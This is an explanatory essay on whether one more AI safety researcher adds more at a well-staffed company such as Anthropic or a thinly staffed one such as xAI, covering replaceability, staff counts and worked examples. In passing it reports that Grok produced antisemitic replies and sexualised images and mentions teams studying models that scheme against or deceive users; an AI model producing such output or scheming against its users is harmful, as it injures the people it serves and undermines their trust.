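# Where one more AI safety researcher adds most: well-staffed or thinly staffed AI companies

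## What does it mean to ask where one more safety hire matters most?

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems also employ people to stop those systems from causing serious harm. Some research how to make AI models behave as their makers intend. Others test models before release, build safeguards against misuse, or write the company's rules on what it may release and when. "Safety hire" here means any of these people. A well-staffed company has dozens of them or more, and many qualified applicants for each opening. A thinly staffed one has few for its size and the power of its models. Someone who could get a job at either has to ask where one more person would make the most difference.

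Suppose a candidate holds two offers, one from a large safety team at Anthropic and one from a very small team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The argument for xAI is that Anthropic has many applicants. If this candidate declines, Anthropic will hire someone nearly as good, whereas xAI may have nobody else to do the work. The argument for Anthropic is that safety work requires colleagues, computing power and managers who will act on the results, and a newcomer at xAI may have none of these. Research from Anthropic can also help other companies, including xAI.

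Two advisers could agree on every fact about both teams and still recommend different ones to this candidate, because they have different kinds of work in mind or mean different things by "understaffed".

### The companies

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and describes safety as central to its purpose. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops AI models. For several years it let anyone download them under the name Llama.

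xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk had earlier co-founded OpenAI and then clashed with it, and according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Grok's antisemitic replies and sexualised images had overshadowed its technical progress. xAI is no longer a separate company. In February 2026, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Then in October President Trump called for wider use of the term "Super Intelligence", and Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, a change that Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, covered. By the end of that month SpaceX had a "Super Intelligence Partner Network"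 for firms that build on Grok, as Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, reported. "xAI" is still the handiest name for the business at every stage.

### Marginal value, counterfactuals, replaceability and diminishing returns

Marginal value is the difference that one more unit of something makes. People easily confuse it with the average value of the units already there. *Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory article from the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), illustrates the distinction with the old puzzle of water and diamonds. Water is worth far more on average, because everyone would die without it. But a person with a running tap gains almost nothing from another gallon, while another diamond still fetches a high price because diamonds are scarce. Similarly, a candidate for Anthropic's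 safety team is deciding only whether to become its next member, and that person could add rather little even if the team is doing some of the most valuable work in the industry.

A counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, for example if a candidate had not taken a job. If you drive a friend to the station and the bus would have got her there ten minutes later, your lift saved her only ten minutes.

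Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity hires the next applicant, who saves nine, so by taking the job Sophie saves one extra life a week. This result depends on the figure of nine, which MacAskill made up for the example. If the runner-up could save only three, Sophie would be hard to replace, and if the charity could find no one else, she would not be replaceable at all. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill co-founded, came to think it had pressed the argument too hard. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology to readers it may have discouraged from taking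 good jobs.

A candidate with offers from Anthropic and xAI has to compare what would happen at both companies under each choice. If the candidate joins Anthropic, xAI hires the next person on its list or leaves the place empty. If the candidate joins xAI, Anthropic hires its runner-up. The comparison should also include what that runner-up would do if rejected, since, as 80,000 Hours points out in general terms, the person who misses out on a job is free to do good somewhere else. The case for xAI is stronger if Anthropic's runner-up is excellent and would otherwise leave the field. It is weaker if the runner-up would otherwise go to a good nonprofit, because by stepping aside the candidate has mostly moved a capable person from one useful job to another.

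Diminishing returns means that each additional person adds less than the one before. A second cook in a busy restaurant may nearly double the number of meals, while a seventh mostly waits for a free stove. Most work eventually shows diminishing returns, but not always from the start. One person can't carry a piano upstairs, so the second and third carriers add much more than the first. Much of the dispute over small safety teams is about whether a lone hire can get useful work done, like the first cook, or can do little without colleagues, like the first piano carrier.

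Diminishing returns and replaceability often lead to the same conclusion, and people tend to confuse them, but diminishing returns depend on how many people already do the work, while replaceability depends on who else would take the job. A very large team can still have a post that only one applicant could fill, perhaps because it requires a rare mix of biology and machine learning. And the first safety post at a new company can attract a hundred people who would all do it equally well.

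### Three ways a safety hire can do good

The comparison also depends on what work the candidate would do. Safety researcher Mark Xu's post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024) started a useful debate about this by comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind. Xu's case for DeepMind was milder than the case for xAI, since DeepMind already had a safety department, but Xu and the people who replied disagreed over much the same points.

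Some safety work is exportable research, which other companies can use once the researcher's employer publishes or shares it. If someone finds an inexpensive way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and her employer lets her publish it, every developer can copy it and it hardly matters who employed her. One person who replied to Xu said, roughly, that public research shouldn't count for much less because of where it came from. For this kind of work, a candidate should look for the employer with the best research conditions, meaning access to strong models, good colleagues, plenty of computing power and permission to publish. In another reply, someone guessed, but wasn't sure, that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power than DeepMind does.

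Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a broader version of this case in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that a leading company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that its rivals might adopt, by trying out policies that regulators could later impose on everyone, and by gathering data on what advanced AI can do. All three do most of their good outside the company that pays for them. Karnofsky has an obvious stake in the answer because he is married to Anthropic's president, which he acknowledged in the interview. He also said he doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

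Published safety research helps another company only if someone there applies it, though. A rival may read a paper on a new safeguard and never build it, because nobody on its staff has the time or the interest. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described a company that doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) very seriously but employs about ten people who do. In this scenario, researchers elsewhere, who would far outnumber those ten, could make them much more effective by producing work for them to put into practice. If that is right, the two offers are less opposed than they look, because a safety hire at xAI becomes more useful as the published research improves, and the research does more good when someone at xAI can apply it.

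In-house safety work is the testing, safeguards and advice that reduce risk only from the employer's own models. For example, a researcher at xAI might check whether a new version of Grok would help someone make a biological weapon, then build a filter to stop it. A researcher at Anthropic can test Grok from outside, as any member of the public can, but can't install the filter. The value of this work depends on how dangerous the employer's models are and how much of the work its staff already do. Xu used the first point to argue for DeepMind, which has a lot of talent and owns its computers, and so might well build the most capable models. If it does, people who care about safety should want it to have a strong safety department. The same argument applies to xAI only to the extent that Grok keeps up with the leading models. A safeguard on a system that few people use, and that can do little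 harm, isn't worth much even if nobody else would have built it.

A safety hire can also influence what the company decides: whether to delay a release, how much computing power to give to safety, whether to support a new law. Some have a formal role in approving releases, and others are colleagues whose judgement an executive trusts. The replies to Xu diverged most on this kind of influence. Xu doubted that most of a researcher's impact comes from the research itself, and so gave less weight to the politics and bureaucracy that might slow research at DeepMind. One commenter replied that a larger and more bureaucratic organisation is also harder to influence, so a person who hopes to change decisions might do better at Anthropic. Another wanted to focus on getting one company's safety culture to a good enough standard, and thought that Anthropic could reach it but DeepMind was too far from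 it to do so. That commenter had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence both organisations, but this is one person's opinion, and a DeepMind employee in the same discussion was urging readers to apply.

Most jobs mix these kinds of work, but the case for joining a large team is usually easiest to make for research that other companies can use, and the case for joining a small team is easiest to make for in-house work. People disagree about which team gives a new researcher more influence. One of three safety researchers may be heard more easily than one of a hundred, but a company may have only three because its leaders don't want to hear from them.

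### What "understaffed" can mean

People who call a company's safety team understaffed may mean that the company has few safety staff for its size and the power of its models. They may mean that few qualified people apply. Or they may mean that the team lacks leadership support, in that the people who decide on releases and budgets are unwilling to act on safety advice when that requires a sacrifice. A company can have any one of these problems without the others, and each affects the candidate's decision differently.

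Suppose a company with few safety staff has approved three new places, and hundreds of people want them. A candidate who accepts one takes it from somebody else, just as at a well-staffed company. The team's small size does not make the candidate harder to replace. A fourth place would help, but only management can create it.

A company can be short of applicants for reasons that have little to do with how it treats safety. Xu had heard that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. He also noted that DeepMind had only recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had earlier picked Anthropic for its location now had an alternative. Where habit or geography keeps applicants away, a good candidate may be hard to replace and still have colleagues, funding and a chance to be heard.

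A safety team can also lack support even when it appears well staffed. If nobody reads the reports of a hospital's twenty safety inspectors, a twenty-first would change nothing, however able they were and however many other people had applied for the job.

A small safety team is most promising to join when the company's leaders want more safety staff and have the budget but can't find suitable people. A new hire there would be hard to replace, and leaders would listen to them. Often, though, a team is small because leaders care little about safety. They approve few positions, and strong candidates hear about it and stay away. The same conditions that make a new hire hard to replace at such a company also make it likely that the hire will get little done. A newly formed team may be just as small simply because it is new.

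The two can look identical from outside. To help tell them apart, 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. A manager who says the job would go to the next person on the list is describing a role in which the candidate is replaceable. If the post would stay open for another six months, the candidate can ask how long it has already been open, who approved it, and when the company last held back a release because its safety staff objected.

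## How many people work on safety at each AI company?

Most of the companies don't disclose how many people they have working on safety. Of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only xAI gave a number in any of the last three rounds of an industry survey that asked for one, and it reported four people. Outsiders have estimated the others' numbers, but estimates for the same company can differ more than tenfold, mostly because they count different jobs.

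### xAI had two to four safety staff in 2025

The best-known figure for xAI comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two of their sources said the company's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The xAI team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon.

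xAI's own count is close to this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. One question asks how many full-time-equivalent technical staff (two half-timers count as one) work on teams devoted mainly to technical safety research. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI listed three people under "AI Safety Engineer". They did long-term research and also worked on filters and on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. xAI listed one more person under "Product Safety", whom the Post's sources may have left out. Since the company and the newspaper's sources agree to within a person or two, this is the most solid headcount for any of the five companies.

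Both numbers leave out some people around Musk whose work touched on safety. The social network X had its own safety teams, which warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, those teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI also had hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers to help engineers improve them. Their labels presumably affect what Grok will and won't do, but few people would count tutors as safety staff.

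### OpenAI has 15 safety staff, or dozens, or about 200

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson compared the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies with their total staff. Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She calls the count behind this "a rough estimate" in the column's free opening, and the rest is behind a paywall.

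The detailed numbers in circulation come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news site. It reports Olson's count of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The count doesn't include Meta, and it puts OpenAI at around 200. According to the summary, Olson's counting method is undisclosed and "safety" is undefined, so 373 looks more precise than it is. If the summary is right, subtracting OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, but the split between them is unknown.

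*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post from the year before, has much smaller numbers. It tries to list every organisation that works on AI safety and estimate how many people each has. For technical safety work, it gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. It gives five to Meta's "superintelligence alignment and safety" group, which it dates to 2025, and doesn't list xAI. A second list, for governance and other non-technical work, adds ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On these figures, the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, has a larger safety team than any AI company.

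### Why the counts disagree

The forum post probably missed some people. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what the post's comments describe as an intuitive guess. One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author accepted that the figures could be too low. A third reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years had consistently risen since an earlier version of the post, and calculated that if this pattern continued, the true numbers might be 1.5 to 2 times those in the post.

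The governance figures are even less reliable. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a reader asked why the list included DeepMind but not other AI companies with governance staff. The author replied that the non-technical numbers involved guessing what fraction of each organisation worked on AI safety, and promised to add more companies. The fuller list includes OpenAI but still has no governance entry for Anthropic.

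Undercounting can't explain the whole gap, though. The forum post lists 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Doubling that, to allow for the worst undercount the reader suggested, gives 170. Adding a year's growth at 21%, the post's estimate for the whole technical field, brings the total to a little over 200, and adding the 20 governance staff brings it to about 225. Olson's total for the same three companies is about 370, which leaves nearly 150 people unexplained. Most of them probably do jobs that the post didn't count.

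The forum post was meant to count teams that work full-time on "advancing technical AI safety or interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model). That covers alignment research but leaves out other work that could count as safety. An engineer who maintains the filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas probably isn't advancing the science of safety, but does reduce serious harm. Red-teamers attack their own company's model to find its weaknesses, and may or may not publish anything. Policy staff write the rules for releases. Content moderators deal with abuse and spam, which may have little to do with how a model behaves. Olson's column refers to "safety-oriented roles", which could include all of these people. The forum post also points out that many employees might work on safety only some of the time.

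Figures from the Chinese developer Z.ai suggest how much a reported safety headcount can depend on which teams a company includes. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical safety staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data.) About half a year later, it answered the same question with "10+" for a single "Safety Center". Z.ai may have cut its staff, but it may just as well have counted different teams.

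The big American companies could clear up much of this by each publishing how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked them again for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, including one that tests for dangerous capabilities and one that studies whether models scheme against their users. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a red team and safeguards, "and more". Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. None of the three said how many people these teams had, and Google DeepMind gave no number either. xAI didn't respond to the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

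The most useful headcount for a candidate is the one that matches the work they would do. For an interpretability researcher, the relevant figure for OpenAI is closer to 15 than to 200, and a company with a huge safeguards operation might still have very few interpretability researchers. For someone who builds misuse filters, the larger figure is a better guide to how crowded the work is.

### Safety staff per 1,000 employees

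Four safety staff would be plenty at a company of fifty people, so it helps to compare companies by safety staff as a share of total staff. But the figures for total staff are not much more reliable than those for safety staff.

Olson's numbers, as Mentat reports them, work out at 34 safety staff per 1,000 employees across the four companies. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) mentions that OpenAI plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, nearly double the number in March, which implies it had a little over 4,000 then. If 200 of them worked on safety, that was somewhat under 50 per 1,000, and if only 15 did, it was fewer than four. If OpenAI grows to 8,000 employees and still has 200 safety staff, it will have 25 per 1,000.

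Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). The forum post's 40 safety researchers would make eight per 1,000 employees, but that count is from 2025, when the company was smaller, so the ratio then was probably higher. If all 170 people left over from Olson's count worked at Anthropic and none at DeepMind, the ratio would be 34 per 1,000. The real figure on a broad definition must be lower than that, unless Anthropic was a good deal smaller in March than in June.

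The reference site Longterm Wiki gives xAI 4,000 employees by 2025, which would mean one safety worker per 1,000 employees. That total is doubtful. If xAI and OpenAI each had about 4,000 people, only about 3,000 of Olson's 11,000 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet Anthropic alone reportedly had 5,000 a few months later. At least one of these numbers must be far from correct. Whatever its exact headcount, xAI had a smaller share of safety staff than the group average, because its four safety staff would match that average only if it had fewer than 120 employees, and it had hundreds of tutors alone.

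| Company | Technical safety researchers, 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | Broader counts, 2025 and early 2026 | Safety staff per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Part of about 170, shared with Google DeepMind (Mentat) | 8 to 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Part of the same 170 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 (Mentat) | 4 to 50 |
| Meta | 5 | Unknown | Unknown |
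| xAI | Not on the list | 2 or 3 (Siddiqui and colleagues); 4 by its own count (Future of Life Institute) | About 1 |

Anthropic comes first on the narrow count and OpenAI third. Adding governance staff brings Google DeepMind level with Anthropic at 40, but only because the list has no governance staff for Anthropic. OpenAI comes first on the broad count, with 200 people, more than Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Meta would probably come first if the count included everyone who moderates content, because Facebook and Instagram need many moderators, but that wouldn't help a candidate learn who tests Meta's AI models. Dividing Meta's safety staff by its whole workforce would be misleading for the same reason, so the right comparison is with the people who build its AI.

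xAI comes last, or doesn't appear, in every count that tries to measure work on AI models. So the contrast between xAI and the three best-staffed companies doesn't depend on the definition, whereas any claim that Anthropic's safety team is larger or smaller than OpenAI's does.

### What the job openings show

Job advertisements are easier to count than staff because companies have to publish them. For the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading companies' openings in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research of all kinds made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, and both shares had risen steeply in a year.

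Their analysis doesn't have a separate category for safety, but it can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on OpenAI's safety openings. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which made up 3% of its total, so it was advertising around 700 roles. About 50 of these (7%) were in research, and many of the research roles must have been for making models more capable. Unless OpenAI lists a lot of safety jobs under engineering or policy, it was advertising at most a few dozen safety roles in March.

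These numbers are a poor guide to how many people will get hired. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might lead to one hire, ten, or none. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet.

Openings matter more at xAI, because a handful of hires would noticeably change the size of its safety staff. After the outcry over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, xAI pushed to recruit for its AI safety team and advertised new safety roles, Siddiqui and colleagues reported. One role was to build systems that detect abuse, spam and child-safety violations, and another was to manage law enforcement requests. Child-safety filters on an image generator prevent serious harm, and xAI needed them. But xAI could fill jobs like these and still have only two or three people checking whether Grok can help someone build a cyberweapon.

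### Are xAI and Meta still thinly staffed?

The latest evidence on each company's safety teams is from June 2026, so any answer for the end of the year is partly a guess.

xAI's safety team is very probably still small. The 2026 index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and advised the company to build a substantial one. xAI hadn't answered the survey, though, so the index could have missed a team that nobody mentions in public. The recruiting push may have brought in several people, but three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. xAI started from about four safety staff and would have had to grow that team tenfold to reach even the "dozens" that its rivals had in 2025. If it really has 4,000 employees, it would need about 135 safety staff to match the average in Olson's count. Growth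 on that scale within a year is possible for a company with Musk's money, but people outside the company would probably have noticed it.

Meta is harder to judge. The only number available is the forum post's five, one person's guess about a group in its first year. Since then Meta has published a fuller safety framework, and it referred the Future of Life Institute to a safety and preparedness report on its Muse Spark model. The institute's reviewers moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, with a D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with an F. Five people would struggle to test a leading model and write these documents, so the team is probably larger now. It could have 15 people or 80. If the guess of five was about right, Meta's new group was thinly staffed in 2025, but there isn't enough evidence to say the same of Meta in late 2026. A candidate with an offer there would do best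 to ask the hiring manager how many people work on safety.

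## If a candidate turns down an oversubscribed team, what is lost?

When a strong candidate turns down a crowded safety team, the loss is usually greater than the difference in skill between the candidate and the person hired instead. That person gives up other work to take the job, and that work can be worth far more than a small difference in skill. Some teams also have no fixed number of places and will make room for anyone good enough, so a candidate who declines may not be replaced at all.

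### Where the argument came from

The replaceability argument began as a case for taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary. It is the last of four reasons MacAskill gives in his paper why Sophie, the charity doctor, might do more good that way. Another doctor would replace her at the charity, but whoever got the well-paid job in her place would probably donate very little. Later in the paper, MacAskill guesses that half of the good a typical graduate does in a charity job would happen anyway, so he doesn't assume that a replacement always saves nine lives for every ten. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than the example, but doesn't elaborate.

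Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, had already examined the complications in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He called comparing a worker with the person who would have had the job instead the "Simple Analysis", and argued that it stops too early. The person who steps in would otherwise have done some other job, which somebody else may then fill, and so on. Todd called this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect" and proposed a "Sophisticated Analysis" that accounts for every step.

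In its early days, though, 80,000 Hours sometimes gave readers the simple version and suggested that their direct impact in a job was typically near zero. Some people misused the argument to conclude that there was no point in working for a high-impact nonprofit, since another applicant would do the job anyway, and others used it to excuse taking a harmful job. When 80,000 Hours backed away from the simple version in 2015, it pointed out that the employer might not find anyone else at that salary, and that the top candidate might be much better than the second. Even if half of someone's large apparent impact would have happened anyway, the other half is still substantial.

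The following year, 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) recommended that people who share the same goals each work where they have the greatest comparative advantage within the group, rather than compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a safety team with a fixed number of places has one open. The candidate would produce 100 units of useful work there, and the next applicant would produce 92. On a naive calculation, the candidate adds 8 units by joining, so any other job where they would add more than 8 looks better.

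But the next applicant will do something else if the team doesn't hire them. Suppose they would go to a small nonprofit and do work worth 50 units, in a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the candidate joins the team, the two of them produce 150. If the candidate declines, the next applicant produces 92 on the team and the candidate does other work, worth *x*.

| | Candidate | Next applicant | Total |
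|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate joins the team | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Candidate declines | *x* | 92 | 92 + *x* |

Joining is better if 150 is more than 92 + *x*, which means *x* must be less than 58. The naive rule is wrong whenever the alternative is worth between 8 and 58. For example, a candidate following it with an alternative worth 30 would turn the team down, and the total would be 122 instead of 150.

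The figure of 8 is right for the team, which gets 100 units instead of 92. But the candidate's choice also decides whether the nonprofit gets its 50, so the total effect includes both.

In the example, a place on the team raises the next applicant's output by 42, from 50 to 92. By comparative advantage, the candidate should take the place only if it raises their own output by more than that. A candidate who would produce 100 on the team and 70 elsewhere gains only 30, so the place should go to the next applicant, even though the candidate is better at the job.

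The threshold depends heavily on the 50 units assumed for the next applicant's work elsewhere. If that applicant would instead leave AI safety and do nothing useful for it, the threshold drops to 8 and the naive answer is correct. If the applicant would take a job making models more powerful and do 20 units of harm there, the threshold is even negative, at 100 − 20 − 92 = −12. The candidate should then decline even if their alternative is worth nothing, because the next applicant would take the safety post instead of the harmful job.

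This may be a concern at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in August that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company went public in November at a price that valued the average employee's stake at more than $40 million. An applicant who wants that kind of money and doesn't get a safety job may well take any job at any AI company that pays as well. It is hard to know how many applicants to safety teams are like this, though probably fewer than among applicants for sales jobs.

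### What if other people want the fallback job too?

Now suppose the nonprofit has another applicant, a third person who would take the job if the next applicant didn't, and would produce 45 there. If the next applicant does take it, the third person would produce 20 elsewhere.

If the candidate joins the team, the three of them produce 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 units. If the candidate declines, they produce *x* + 92 + 45 = *x* + 137, so the threshold falls from 58 to 33. Turning the team down loses less when there is competition for the fallback job, because the nonprofit gets someone nearly as good either way.

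The chain can go on for many more steps, and what happens at its end matters most. If the third person gives up on AI safety, the 20 becomes zero and the threshold is only 13. If the third person instead does work worth 40 in a post that would have stayed empty, the threshold is 53. By joining the team, the candidate in effect adds one more person to the field, so the benefit depends on whether the field has useful work for that extra person.

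*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a forum post by a policy worker, describes a chain of hires that leaves each of three charities with a somewhat better developer. A software developer takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up, who is almost as good, goes to Charity B instead, and the developer B would have hired goes to Charity C, in place of someone who wasn't really qualified. But the post doesn't cover that last person's next job, whose value should also be counted.

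### How far ahead is the candidate?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random. Whether the best two of hundreds of applicants were almost equally good depended on how ability was distributed.

If ability is spread like height, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the favourite is a modest setback. But if ability is spread more like income or academic citations, where a few people have many times the average, the gap can grow as more people apply. A bigger pool contains more people who might come close to the best, but it is also more likely to contain one person far better than everyone else. The second effect was stronger with the spread that 80,000 Hours chose, and the two effects cancelled out with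 a narrower spread.

80,000 Hours didn't know which kind of spread is more realistic. It suspected that in difficult, creative work such as academic research, a few people are far ahead, but it had also seen some evidence that even doctors' output is spread more like height. Employers also can't measure ability perfectly. When a second spreadsheet included errors in the employer's judgements, the gaps shrank, because the person who looks best is sometimes just the luckiest.

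Large teams often hire several people at once. If a team has ten places and any of the ten chosen candidates declines, the place goes to the eleventh-best applicant. In the spreadsheet with the wider spread, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. So the team loses almost nothing if a candidate who barely got an offer declines, but it loses the whole difference between first and eleventh if the best candidate does. If the replacement in the invented example were the eleventh applicant, who would produce 60 instead of 92, and the fallback job were still worth 50, the threshold for the top candidate would be 90.

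Candidates usually don't know where they ranked. A hiring manager does, at least roughly, and may say so if asked.

### What if the team can add places?

A team that has two excellent applicants for one place may simply find the money for another. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* looked at the general form of this question: if one more person enters a line of work, how many more jobs come into being? In an ordinary labour market the answer is between zero and one, and it depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls when pay falls by 1%. (Both are given here as positive sizes.)

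Suppose that at the current salary there are exactly as many jobs as people who want them, and then one more person arrives. Pay falls slightly, so employers create some jobs and some existing workers leave for other fields. Pay stops falling when the new jobs and the departures add up to one, which makes room for the newcomer. Because both are responses to the same fall in pay, the ratio of new jobs to departures is *d* to *s*. Total employment therefore rises by the number of new jobs, which is *d*/(*d* + *s*).

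If the two elasticities are equal, one more entrant adds half a job. If workers leave three times as readily as employers create jobs, an entrant adds a quarter of a job. Todd, in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, put the normal range at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs per entrant. 80,000 Hours expected charities to be in the upper half of that range, because people who care about a cause don't leave over a small drop in pay. The same is probably true of many safety researchers.

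It would be hard to get a more exact figure. In two studies of how readily nurses move in and out of individual hospitals, estimates of the elasticity of supply range from 0.1 to 3.8. If the elasticity of demand were 1, the formula would give 0.91 of a job for the lowest estimate and 0.21 for the highest. Nurses are a large and well-studied workforce, and there is far less data on AI safety researchers.

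The formula is more useful at its extremes. When the number of places is fixed, *d* is zero and one more applicant adds no jobs. 80,000 Hours thought this was roughly true of British medical schools, and it is also what the 100, 92 and 50 example assumed. (The candidate still adds something in that example because the two applicants differ in skill. The formula treats all workers as equally good.)

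A team at the other extreme hires everyone who meets a certain standard, however many there are, at the current salary, so *d* is enormous and *d*/(*d* + *s*) is close to one. This is sometimes called threshold hiring, an idea that 80,000 Hours took from Kuhn. 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities and had said publicly that it struggled to find people who met its criteria. Someone who took a job at GiveWell probably increased its staff by nearly one person.

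If the team in the invented example hired this way, it would take both applicants. The candidate would displace nobody, so joining would add the full 100 units and the threshold would be 100. A candidate who thinks there is an even chance the team works like this should use 79, halfway between 58 and 100. This assumes that the extra person is as useful as the people already there, which may not be true on a very large team.

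From outside, a team with a high bar can look like a team with few places, because both reject hundreds of people. If a team with a high bar gets a hundred applications for every hire, it may have rejected the other 99 because they weren't good enough, and may still be looking. So candidates who hear that ratio can't safely assume, as they often do, that someone just as good is waiting.

It isn't clear which description fits Anthropic's safety teams. The company tripled in size in about a year and had 5,300 employees by December 2026, and Fore reports that going public raised $81 billion, so it could afford more safety researchers. That suggests the number of places on a team isn't fixed for long, even if it's set in a given month. But when MATS, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that internal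 headcount rules had stopped some of the larger organisations, which it didn't name, from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

### How much competition is there?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people apply to its safety teams or what share of them it hires. The best figures come from the programmes that train people for this kind of work, typically earlier in their careers.

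The largest set is from MATS, whose mentors include members of Anthropic's alignment science team. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, just over 5%. None of the four previous rounds had more than 1,454 applications. About 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors rank the applicants, and about one in five of them received an offer.

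Some of the growth may not reflect more people who could do the work. One reader of the forum post *New talent is coming to AI safety* pointed out that employers now have to sort through applications written with the help of AI, and that applicants might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job opening. The reader also thought a lot of talent was going unused.

Anthropic's own fellowship is a more direct route into the company. Fellows spend some months on a safety research project with an Anthropic mentor. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it planned to take only 10 to 15 fellows. In a later advert, it said that over 40% of previous fellows had received full-time offers, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50%, which may reflect differences between cohorts. So even among people whom Anthropic had already selected,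 funded and watched at work, about half or more didn't get an offer. Anthropic also says it has helped many others go on to safety work at other organisations. Adverts present things favourably, but if this is true, people who narrowly miss a job at Anthropic often have a useful fallback, like the applicant who would do work worth 50.

Despite the apparent supply of good people, hiring managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* described how hard it was to find people who care deeply about the risks and can lead work independently. The mismatch isn't new. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* describes surveys from 2017 and 2018 that asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much they would give up in donations to keep a recent hire. The median answers were several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee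 and millions for a senior one, yet the same organisations hired slowly and sometimes turned away people who looked qualified.

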